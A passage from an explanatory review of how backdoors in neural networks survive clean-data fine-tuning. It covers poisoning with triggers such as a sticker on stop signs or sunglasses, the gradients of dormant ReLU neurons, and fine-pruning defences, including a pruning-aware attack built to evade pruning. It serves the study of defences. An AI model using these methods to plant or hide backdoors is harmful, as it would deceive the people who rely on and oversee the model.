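# Dormant neurons and the survival of backdoors under clean-data fine-tuning

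## What are backdoors, dormant neurons and clean-data fine-tuning?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its owner expects. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data, and sometimes by editing the network's weights directly. Clean-data fine-tuning, the obvious remedy, means training the network a little further on ordinary, correctly labelled examples. Afterwards, the network stays accurate on ordinary inputs, but the trigger often still works. One long-standing explanation is that the backdoor sits in dormant neurons, which ordinary inputs do not activate, so training on those inputs barely changes them.

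The problem arises whenever people use networks that someone else trained. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Vassilev warned in slides on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology website that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". Most of the early experiments concern image classifiers, the best known of which recognizes traffic signs.

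### One classifier, from poisoning to repair

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find U.S. traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Suppose a car maker pays an outside firm to train such a network. The firm adds mislabelled pictures to the training set. They show stop signs with a yellow square at the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, but are labelled "speed limit". The yellow square is called the trigger, and adding the mislabelled pictures is called poisoning.

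The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, but papers use different denominators. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of triggered examples by the number of clean ones, so they would call ten triggered pictures per hundred clean ones a rate of 10%, although those pictures are 9.1% of the whole training set. Rates in the early experiments were high. Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the data was enough in a test on handwritten digits. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt the traffic-sign attack and added one triggered copy of every training image, so triggered images made up 50% of the training set.

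After the firm hands over the trained network, the car maker tests it on held-back pictures to measure its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, clean accuracy was 89.3% for the network with the yellow-square backdoor and 90.0% for an honestly trained one. None of the test pictures has a yellow square on it, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor, and the car maker puts the network into use.

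The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger, a yellow sticker, as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

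Some attackers want only a wrong answer, no matter which. Liu and colleagues score that case by comparing accuracy with and without the trigger:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs)

A network that classifies 80% of clean signs and 20% of triggered ones correctly therefore scores 75%. The two versions of the measure are not interchangeable, because a sticker can hide part of a sign and cause mistakes unrelated to the backdoor, which the formula counts as successes for the attacker.

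Now suppose the car maker grows suspicious. It has the network's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures. It does not have the poisoned data, does not know the trigger, and may not know whether a backdoor exists. Defenders in the research literature are usually in this position. They can measure clean accuracy but not attack success rate, so they have no direct way of telling whether a repair worked. Researchers can report both measures because they planted the backdoor themselves.

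The car maker could rule out a backdoor planted by the firm by training a new network from scratch, but it hired the firm to avoid doing that. It could instead try clean-data fine-tuning, which means training the whole network further on its clean pictures, with the usual loss, starting from the weights it received. This is much faster. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on AlexNet, an image network from 2012, finished within an hour, while training it from scratch took more than six days. When they fine-tuned their traffic-sign network on clean data, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 92%.

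### Neurons, channels and pruning

To see why anyone would blame dormant neurons for that result, it helps to know what a neuron computes. It takes the outputs of the previous layer, *x*, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

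output = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

The neuron outputs 3 if the sum is 3, and 0 if the sum is −2. This output is called the neuron's activation.

Image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the whole image and computes this formula at every position with the same weights. The result, called a channel, is a map of where the filter's pattern appears in the image. The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network has 256 channels. Pruning research generally treats a whole channel as one neuron, since all its values depend on the same filter. A channel is silent on an image only if all its values are zero.

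Pruning means permanently removing neurons from a trained network. Engineers first used it to make networks smaller and faster, because many networks lose little accuracy when a large share of their neurons is removed. As a defence against backdoors, it differs from fine-tuning, which keeps every neuron and uses the gradient to find the small change in the weights that most reduces the error on the training examples. Pruning needs no gradient, but someone has to decide which neurons to remove.

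Ideally the defender would prune the backdoor neurons, meaning those whose removal weakens the backdoor. Finding them by that definition requires triggered inputs, which the defender lacks. Dormant neurons are much easier to find, because the defender can run clean pictures through the network and record which neurons stay inactive. The pruning defence relies on the two groups largely overlapping, but the definitions don't guarantee that they do. A neuron can be dormant because it does nothing at all, and one that is active on ordinary traffic signs can still be essential to the backdoor.

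### Two meanings of "dormant"

The literature uses "dormant" both for neurons that are exactly zero on every clean input and for neurons whose average activation is low. Both uses occur in *Fine-Pruning*, where Liu and colleagues define a dormant neuron as one whose output is zero but prune neurons in order of average activation on the clean data, starting with the lowest.

Neurons with low average activation can behave differently on clean data. For example, over a thousand clean pictures, neuron A might output 0 every time, neuron B might output 5 on ten pictures and 0 on the rest, and neuron C might output 0.05 every time. B and C both average 0.05, so in a layer where most neurons average 2 or 3, a ranking by average activation puts all three at the bottom. But clean-data fine-tuning has some activation to act on in B and C, and none in A. An explanation of backdoor survival that relies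 on a neuron being exactly silent therefore applies to A, but how far it holds for B and C has to be measured.

Even when "silent" means an output of exactly zero, whether a neuron counts as silent depends on the sample. A neuron that stays at zero on a thousand pictures may fire on the next one, so a defender with little clean data will find more silent neurons than a defender with a lot.

Reinforcement-learning researchers use "dormant neurons" for a different phenomenon. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) report that the number of inactive neurons grows steadily as an agent trains, which harms the agent's ability to learn.

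### What Gu and colleagues saw

The link between backdoors and silent neurons goes back to *BadNets*. In the network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, and they suspected that this was partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. For the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network, they plotted the difference between the average activations on clean and triggered pictures. Three groups of neurons stood out. By their account, these neurons fired if and only if the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons in the layer.

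"If and only if" is a stronger claim than Gu and colleagues' plot of averages supports. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so an average of exactly zero would mean that the neuron output zero on every picture in the sample. But the plot shows the averages as colours on a scale that runs to about 50, which makes zero indistinguishable from a small positive number. Readers can therefore see that the averages were low, but not whether they were exactly zero.

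They next tested whether the backdoor would survive a change of task. A user downloads the backdoored U.S. network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged, widens the final layer to five outputs, and retrains the three fully connected layers at the end of the network from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The table gives the resulting accuracies, and its last column shows the result of applying Liu and colleagues' formula to them. The U.S. rows are for the version of the attack that aims at a random wrong label.

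| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. signs, honestly trained | 90.0% | 82.0% | 9% |
| U.S. signs, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Swedish signs, from the honest U.S. network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Swedish signs, from the backdoored U.S. network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 18% |
| The same, with the trigger-responsive neurons scaled up 20-fold | 68.3% | 45.1% | 34% |
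| The same, scaled up 100-fold | 59.4% | 30.8% | 48% |

The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. With the trigger present, accuracy on Swedish signs fell by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for the network that had never had a backdoor. Gu and colleagues report an average drop of 25% in their abstract, which fits the 20-fold version and not the plain one. Some of the drop in individual classes was unrelated to a backdoor. On Swedish warning signs, the sticker lowered accuracy by 17 points even in the network that had never had one.

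The neurons that responded to the trigger were in the last convolutional layer, which the user froze during retraining. The layer's weights could not change, whether the neurons were dormant or active, so the same neurons had to keep firing on triggered Swedish signs, as Gu and colleagues confirmed. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive a common way of reusing networks, but it does not show whether dormancy protects a neuron from fine-tuning, because these neurons were not fine-tuned.

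For the last two rows of the table, Gu and colleagues scaled up the response of the three groups of neurons before the transfer. Accuracy on triggered signs fell further, which is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the backdoor rather than merely accompany it. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4% at the highest setting, which is odd if the neurons were silent on clean signs. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues describe the scaling as multiplying both weights and biases, which leaves a zero output at zero under a ReLU. The most likely explanation is that some of the neurons did fire on some clean Swedish signs, though the published figures do not settle it.

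### Spare capacity

*BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, explains how one network can hold two behaviours by first describing a design with two networks. One is a clean classifier, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classifier whenever the second network finds the trigger. An attacker cannot deliver that design because the customer has fixed the architecture, so training on poisoned data has to fit both jobs into one network. Liu and colleagues concluded that networks vulnerable to backdoors must have "spare learning capacity", and they credited the underlying observation to *BadNets*. In their account, the attack takes over neurons that clean inputs leave idle. Dunnett and colleagues also credit *BadNets* with the hypothesis behind most pruning defences, that some parts of a backdoored network belong to the main task and others to the backdoor.

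Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make the idea of spare capacity precise. They consider a learner that picks a two-label classifier from a fixed class and fits its training data perfectly. They define the memorization capacity of the problem as the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the learner could attach any labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. Such sets have to lie outside ordinary data, as pictures with an unusual sticker do. By their criteria, a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity is above zero for sets of triggered inputs. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these theorems, along with a more general one showing that a capacity of at least *k* allows *k* attacks with *k* different triggers at once.

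A simple example is a linear classifier that takes two numbers as input and outputs the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If *x*₂ is always 0 in ordinary data, *w*₂ has no effect on ordinary inputs. Poisoned examples with *x*₂ = 1 can then push *w*₂ to whatever value the attacker needs without changing clean accuracy. Here *x*₂ corresponds to a neuron that is dormant in the strict sense. Manoj and Blum prove the general case, in which ordinary data occupies only some of the available dimensions and the trigger moves the input in a direction along which ordinary data never varies.

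Memorization capacity does not imply that a backdoor will use dormant neurons. It is a property of the whole class of classifiers and does not determine where in a deep network the extra behaviour will sit. Training might use idle neurons for it, or might equally use neurons that are already active, since a ReLU neuron can signal by how strongly it fires as well as by whether it fires. Liu and colleagues made this point and built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons.

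So the spare-capacity idea makes backdoors unsurprising but doesn't establish where in the network they are. We need evidence from trained networks to determine whether dormancy explains why backdoors survive clean-data fine-tuning. We also need it to determine whether a backdoor outside the dormant neurons is easier to erase, either because it relies on shared neurons, which also serve normal behaviour, or because it is spread over many neurons that each contribute a little.

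## Why would fine-tuning leave a dormant neuron unchanged?

Each step of fine-tuning changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss on the training examples would change if that weight changed slightly. If a ReLU neuron is off on every clean example, slightly changing its weights doesn't affect the network's output on those examples, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave this as the reason clean-data fine-tuning had so little effect on their traffic-sign backdoor.

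The observation is older than research on backdoors. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a warning from the paper that introduced the leaky ReLU, a variant of the ReLU activation function, that gradient-based training will not adjust a unit that never activates. Engineers saw this as a defect because an inactive neuron is wasted capacity. Backdoor researchers now use it to explain why defences fail. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives it as the reason standard fine-tuning is ineffective.

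### The gradient of a single neuron

Consider one ReLU neuron with input weights *w*, bias *b* and output weight *v*. Call its sum *z* = *w* · *x* + *b* and its output *h* = max(0, *z*). The neuron adds *v* · *h* to the score *s* of the attacker's target class:

*s* = *v* · *h* + *r*

Here *r* stands for everything the rest of the network adds to that score. The network chooses the class with the highest score. Let *L* be the loss on one example and let *δ* = ∂*L*/∂*s*, the rate at which the loss rises with the target score. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, *δ* is simply the probability that the network gives the target class, minus 1 if the target class is the correct answer. The chain rule then gives the three gradients:

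∂*L*/∂*v* = *δ* · *h*

∂*L*/∂*b* = *δ* · *v* · *g*(*z*)

∂*L*/∂*w* = *δ* · *v* · *g*(*z*) · *x*

The factor *g*(*z*) is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when *z* is negative. When the neuron is off, *h* and *g*(*z*) are both zero, so all three gradients are zero. This is because *v* multiplies an output of zero, while *w* and *b* act through the ReLU, which is flat below zero. If the neuron stays off on every clean example throughout fine-tuning, the average gradient is always zero and gradient descent leaves *w*, *b* and *v* unchanged.

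The gradient for *w* also contains the factor *x*, so a weight gets no gradient if its input is zero on all clean examples, even when the neuron is active. A weight that responds to the trigger can therefore stay fixed even if its neuron is not dormant.

The same holds in a deep network, where a neuron usually feeds many others. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) expresses the update of a weight as a sum over all paths through the network that include it. A path through a silent neuron contributes nothing to this sum, so if a neuron is silent on every example, the weights connected to it don't change.

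Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, use inactive neurons to prove that common training methods very probably fail to reach the best possible fit in ReLU networks that are wide or deep enough. At *z* = 0, the ReLU has a corner and no ordinary slope. They define the gradient there as the limit of the gradients of smooth approximations, all of which are flat at zero, so the slope counts as 0.

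### A worked example

Suppose the neuron has two inputs, a clean feature present in every image and a trigger feature present only in images that carry the trigger. Let *w* = (0, 4), *b* = −2 and *v* = 3.

A clean image gives the input (1, 0). The sum is 0 · 1 + 4 · 0 − 2 = −2, so the neuron outputs 0, adds nothing to the target score and receives no gradient. An image with the trigger gives the input (1, 1). The sum is 0 · 1 + 4 · 1 − 2 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2 and adds 3 · 2 = 6 to the target score.

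Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels would weaken this neuron quickly. On such an image the network gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, so *δ* is close to 1. The gradients are 2 for *v*, 3 for *b* and (3, 3) for *w*. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes *v* to 2.98, *b* to −2.03 and *w* to (−0.03, 3.97), which lowers the neuron's contribution from 6 to about 5.7. But the defender has only clean images, and after any number of steps on inputs like (1, 0), the neuron's contribution on triggered images is still 6.

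### One clean image in a thousand

Fine-tuning leaves a dormant neuron unchanged only if the neuron stays off for every clean image. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which a ReLU neuron gets no update from a negative input, then a normal update from the positive input that follows. It concludes that ReLU neurons are often inactive in a single training step but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

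Suppose one clean image in a thousand contains something slightly like the trigger and gives the input (1, 0.55). The sum is 2.2 − 2 = 0.2, so the neuron fires weakly. The table compares the gradients, with *δ* left as a symbol because its value depends on the image. The last row uses the same *δ* for all thousand images.

| Input | Output | Gradient for *v* | Gradient for *b* | Gradient for *w* |
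|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Rare clean image (1, 0.55) | 0.2 | 0.2*δ* | 3*δ* | (3*δ*, 1.65*δ*) |
| Triggered image (1, 1) | 2 | 2*δ* | 3*δ* | (3*δ*, 3*δ*) |
| Average of 999 ordinary images and 1 rare one | 0.0002 | 0.0002*δ* | 0.003*δ* | (0.003*δ*, 0.00165*δ*) |

For the same *δ*, the average gradient for *v* is 10,000 times smaller than on a triggered image, and the gradient for *b* is 1,000 times smaller. The weak response reduces only the gradient for *v*. A ReLU that is on has a slope of 1 however weakly it fires, so the gradients for *b* and *w* depend mainly on how often the neuron is on.

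*δ* is usually small on clean images as well, because the network already classifies most of them correctly. Suppose the network gives the target class a probability of 1% on the rare image, whose correct label is something else, so that *δ* = 0.01. If the defender updates the weights after every image with a learning rate of 0.01, one pass through the thousand images lowers the neuron's sum on the rare image by about 0.0007. The sum would take roughly 290 passes to fall from 0.2 to zero, even if *δ* did not shrink along the way. By then fine-tuning has made the neuron fully dormant, since no clean image activates it any more, but its contribution on triggered images has fallen only from 6 to about 5.3, so most of the backdoor remains.

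If the rare image belongs to the target class, the outcome is worse for the defender, because *δ* is then negative and each update strengthens the neuron.

Liu and colleagues give both an exact and an approximate version of the argument. In one passage they conclude that fine-tuning leaves the weights of backdoor neurons unchanged. In their discussion they write that the gradients are "close to 0" and that fine-tuning leaves the neurons "largely unaffected". The approximate version is easier to defend, but it means that how much of the backdoor survives depends on how long and how hard the defender trains.

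Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, studied units with near-zero outputs, using image networks and a simplified model of a single unit. In layers without skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, the trained units were generally active less than half the time, and less often in later layers. The single-unit analysis describes how such units may converge more slowly, which fits the arithmetic above, where a rarely active neuron still learns, but slowly.

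### When the argument is exact

A dormant neuron's weights stay exactly fixed if the activation function is flat below zero, every clean example leaves the neuron off throughout fine-tuning, and each update depends only on the current gradient. Weight decay breaks the last condition, and optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier steps, such as Adam, can break it too. The other two conditions can also fail.

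**A low but nonzero average activation is a poor guide to the gradient.** In the earlier example, neurons B and C have the same average activation, but B fires strongly on ten pictures in a thousand and C fires faintly on all of them. With the same *v* and *δ*, they get the same average gradient for *v*. But because C is on for every picture, its bias gets a hundred times as much gradient as B's, and as much as the bias of a neuron that fires strongly on every picture.

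*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in networks without backdoors. It compares two ways of choosing inactive neurons to reset during training, by low activation and by low gradient, each relative to the layer's average. In plain ReLU networks, both worked about equally well. In a more complex network learning to control a simulated walking dog, the activation measure missed many neurons with low gradients and selected many with high gradients.

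A convolutional channel is even less likely to stay completely inactive, because it can receive gradient from every position in the image. A channel with a 14-by-14 map has 196,000 chances to fire over a thousand clean images. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a channel as inactive only if its whole map is zero on the entire training set, although in practice the paper allows a small threshold.

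**Batch normalization couples examples.** Many image networks standardize a neuron's sum *u* before the ReLU, using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the current batch of images, and then apply a learned scale *γ* and shift *β*:

*z* = *γ* · (*u* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

Whether the neuron is on for an image now depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose *u* is four times the trigger feature and 10% of the images in each original training batch carry the trigger. Then *μ* = 0.4 and *σ* = 1.2. With *γ* = 1.2 and *β* = −1.6, *z* is −2 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones, as in the worked example.

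Now the defender fine-tunes on clean images only. In these images, the trigger feature varies slightly around zero. Batch normalization divides these variations by their own small standard deviation, which rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. The neuron now turns on for any image whose trigger feature is more than 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 9% of images if the variations follow a normal distribution. A neuron that was silent on clean images during the original training can therefore receive gradient during fine-tuning before its weights change. If the defender freezes *μ* and *σ* at their old values, the neuron stays off.

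**Some activations never switch off fully.** Dufort-Labbé and colleagues list leaky ReLU, Swish and GELU as having no hard "off" state. Leaky ReLU keeps a small positive slope below zero, while GELU and Swish are smooth curves that approach zero for very negative inputs without reaching it. If the neuron in the worked example used GELU, a clean image with *z* = −2 would produce an output of about −0.046 and a slope of about −0.085. Its bias would get a gradient of −0.26*δ* on every clean image, about 85 times the magnitude of the average gradient in the one-in-a-thousand case.

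That gradient does not necessarily remove the backdoor. On clean images of other classes, *δ* is positive, so a negative gradient raises the bias. The output weight and the first input weight also rise, and the neuron responds slightly more strongly to the trigger. The difference from ReLU hardly matters far enough below zero, since the slope of GELU is about −0.00000004 at *z* = −6. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* proves that the slope of Swish also tends to zero. Because these functions behave differently, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses separate tests for inactive neurons, checking for near-zero output under ReLU and for low output relative to the batch under Swish and leaky ReLU.

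**Earlier layers can turn a neuron on or off.** Fine-tuning can change the inputs to any neuron after the first layer, because those inputs are the outputs of other neurons. First-layer neurons are unaffected because their inputs are pixels. If the earlier layers begin to give some clean images a trigger feature of 0.6, the sum in the worked example becomes 0.4 and the neuron starts to receive gradient. If instead the trigger feature on triggered images drops from 1 to 0.4, the sum falls to −0.4 and the trigger stops working, even though the neuron's own weights haven't changed. The neurons that Gu and colleagues identified in the traffic-sign network were in the last convolutional layer, so if the defender fine-tuned the whole network, changes in any earlier layer could shift their inputs.

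Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how often inactive neurons recover while the image network ResNet-18 trains from scratch. With Adam, over 99% of the neurons that died never recovered. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end of training, and most recoveries came when the learning rate dropped. These networks had no backdoor, and fine-tuning is usually shorter and gentler than training from scratch, so the results show that dead neurons can recover but not how often they would when fine-tuning is used as a defence.

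In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the same researchers replaced the gradient with random noise applied to every weight, and far fewer neurons died than in ordinary training. They suggest this is because noise also changes the weights of dead neurons, which the gradient does not. Liu and colleagues had proposed adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning as a defence. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because it amounts to starting again from random weights, but Liu and colleagues left open how much a defender would need.

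*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proves that fine-tuning leaves a backdoor's neurons unchanged if no example in the fine-tuning data activates them and their outputs do not depend on any other neurons.

**Later layers can change the effect of an unchanged neuron.** Suppose that on a triggered stop sign the target class scores 6, all from the neuron in the worked example, and the correct class scores 4. If these are the only two classes, the network gives the target class a probability of 88%. Fine-tuning on clean signs might raise the correct class's score on such images to 7. The target class's probability then drops to 27% and the trigger fails, even though *w*, *b* and *v* have not changed.

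Changes in other layers could have caused the traffic-sign network's attack success rate to fall from 99% to 92%, even if its backdoor neurons stayed fixed. The neurons could equally have been slightly active on clean data, so that their weights changed slightly during fine-tuning. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the neurons' activations and gradients.

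## What did the fine-pruning experiments find?

Liu and colleagues compared the activations of several backdoored networks on clean and triggered inputs, but did not measure gradients. They then tried to remove the backdoors by pruning, clean-data fine-tuning, and fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning. Pruning worked well against ordinary backdoors, and fine-pruning also worked against a backdoor designed to survive pruning. The results for fine-tuning alone fit the dormant-neuron explanation less well, because it completely erased one backdoor whose neurons were dormant and left another mostly intact even though its neurons were active on clean inputs.

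### Three backdoored networks

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, each on a different task.

The face-recognition network was DeepID, which has three convolutional layers, then two parallel branches that feed into fully connected layers. It learned to identify 1,283 people from about 90 training images each. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, an idea from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). Liu and colleagues superimposed the sunglasses on the faces of 180 people in the training set and labeled them all as one target person. In their example, the network identifies the actor Mark Wahlberg, wearing the sunglasses, as the actress A.J. Cook. Clean accuracy was 97.8% and the attack success rate was 100%.

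For speech, they trained AlexNet on 3,000 recordings of spoken digits. The trigger was a fixed noise pattern that made the network answer with the next digit up, or "zero" for "nine". They added 300 triggered recordings, about 9% of the enlarged training set. Clean accuracy was 99%, and the attack success rate was 77%, the lowest of the three attacks.

The third network was the traffic-sign detector from *BadNets*, which was backdoored to give a random wrong label to any sign with a Post-it note on it. Its clean accuracy was 84.9%, and its attack success rate, calculated by comparing accuracy with and without the trigger, was 99.1%.

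These backdoors differ in how much they rely on the rest of the network. In the face network, a neuron that detects the sunglasses could cause the misclassification on its own by raising the target person's score, like the single neuron in the worked example above. The speech backdoor can't work that way because its wrong answer depends on the digit. The network still has to recognise the digit and combine it with the trigger, so even an ordinary speech backdoor relies on some of the processing used for clean recordings. If dormancy protects backdoors from fine-tuning, the face backdoor should be the best protected.

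### Pruning the quietest neurons

In the last convolutional layer of the face network, Liu and colleagues found neurons that were quiet on clean faces and active on faces with the sunglasses. They reported the same pattern for speech. Gu and colleagues had already observed it on traffic signs, and the pattern suggested a defence that needs no knowledge of the trigger.

The defender removes neurons one at a time, in order of increasing average activation on clean data, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there affects the network's behaviour more.

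Pruning went through roughly three phases. At first, the removed neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate didn't change. Then pruning reached neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy stayed high. Finally, it reached neurons needed for the normal task, and clean accuracy fell too.

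The attack success rate fell sharply after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer, depending on the task. In a layer with 256 channels, such as the last convolutional layer of the speech and traffic-sign networks, that is about 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When the researchers stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

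A real defender can measure only clean accuracy, so the stopping rule relies on pruning the backdoor neurons before the neurons that matter for clean accuracy. Researchers still use such rules when they run fine-pruning as a baseline. For example, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) chooses the largest pruning ratio between 10% and 95% that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of its original level, then fine-tunes on 1,000 clean samples.

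Most of the 68% to 82% of neurons removed may have been doing nothing, so the figure should not be read as the share that the backdoor occupied. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting and repairing backdoored networks, uses a different ranking. Its method first reconstructs an approximate trigger, then ranks neurons by trigger-activated change, the difference in a neuron's activation with and without the trigger. In four image networks with ordinary backdoors, removing at most 8% of the last convolutional layer in this order brought the attack success rate below 1%. Liu and colleagues used different networks, but the large gap suggests that ranking by clean activation can remove many neurons unnecessarily.

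*Neural Cleanse* also found considerable redundancy among the neurons that carry a backdoor. In the second-to-last layer, the backdoor still worked when every neuron was set to zero except the 1% whose activations the trigger changed most. But on German traffic signs, disabling the backdoor required removing nearly 30% of that layer, because neurons that the trigger changed less could also carry the signal.

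The late collapse is weak evidence about which meaning of "dormant" applies. If the backdoor neurons had output exactly zero on all the clean data, they would have tied with the idle neurons at the bottom of the ranking, and pruning would have removed the two groups in arbitrary order. A distinct first phase that removes only idle neurons suggests that the backdoor neurons had slightly higher average activations on clean data. But a backdoor with many redundant neurons could produce a similar curve, because it might keep working until nearly all of them were gone, even if pruning had been removing them from the start. The pruning curves alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

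### A backdoor in shared neurons

Liu and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could make clean and backdoor behaviour use the same neurons. They built such networks with what they call a pruning-aware attack, designed to confine both behaviours to a small group of neurons and leave the others in the layer quiet. The quiet neurons have the lowest clean activations, so the defender prunes them first, which doesn't affect the backdoor. By the time pruning reaches the backdoor neurons, it is also removing neurons that the normal task needs.

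In the face network built this way, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered images, and the rest responded to both. About 3% of the layer was active in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256 channels) and about 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256).

These small groups of neurons were enough to hold both behaviours with little loss. For faces and speech, clean accuracy and attack success rate were within about a percentage point of those for the ordinary backdoors. The losses were larger for traffic signs, where the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 89.9% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.0%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe clean accuracy as unchanged in all three tasks.

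Pruning now failed in all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had already dropped below 23% when the attack success rate began to fall. In the speech network, the two declined together, and lowering the attack success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, pruning reduced clean accuracy while the attack success rate stayed high.

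A backdoor does not have to use dormant neurons. This is the firmest result in the paper, because a few working examples are enough to show it. Liu and colleagues suggest that, besides making shared neurons fire more strongly, the trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. *NNoculation* (2020) later reported several backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons, and pruning reduced clean accuracy so much that retraining could not restore it.

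### Why combine pruning with fine-tuning?

Fine-pruning starts with the same pruning step and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Liu and colleagues argue that each step removes a kind of backdoor that the other misses. Fine-tuning alone leaves the dormant neurons of an ordinary backdoor in place, but pruning removes them, and fine-tuning then recovers any lost clean accuracy. When the backdoor is in shared neurons, pruning removes only decoys. But clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so fine-tuning updates their weights, which they argue erases the backdoor.

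If the argument is right, fine-tuning alone should do little against the ordinary backdoors and much more against the shared-neuron ones. The researchers' own data can test this prediction. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Task and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
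| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less in all four face and speech networks, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points.

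On traffic signs, a substantial part of the backdoor probably remained. Liu and colleagues rightly point out that the attack success rates of 29% and 37% overstate its remaining effect, because any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker. Using their formula, we can calculate that the two networks correctly classified about 62% and 55% of triggered signs after fine-pruning. In *BadNets*, a network without a backdoor correctly classified 82% of signs with a sticker. The networks are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the sticker's ordinary effect on accuracy seems too small to explain the whole gap.

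### Does the explanation fit the results?

Only the traffic-sign results clearly match the prediction for fine-tuning alone.

In the face recognition network, fine-tuning reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. The backdoor neurons in this network were visibly dormant, and a trigger detector could in principle have worked on its own. The backdoor would have survived if fine-tuning had changed nothing it depended on, so either the dormant neurons were active enough on clean faces to change, or changes in other layers disabled the backdoor. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning "does not always work" against ordinary backdoors, but they don't discuss why it worked so completely here.

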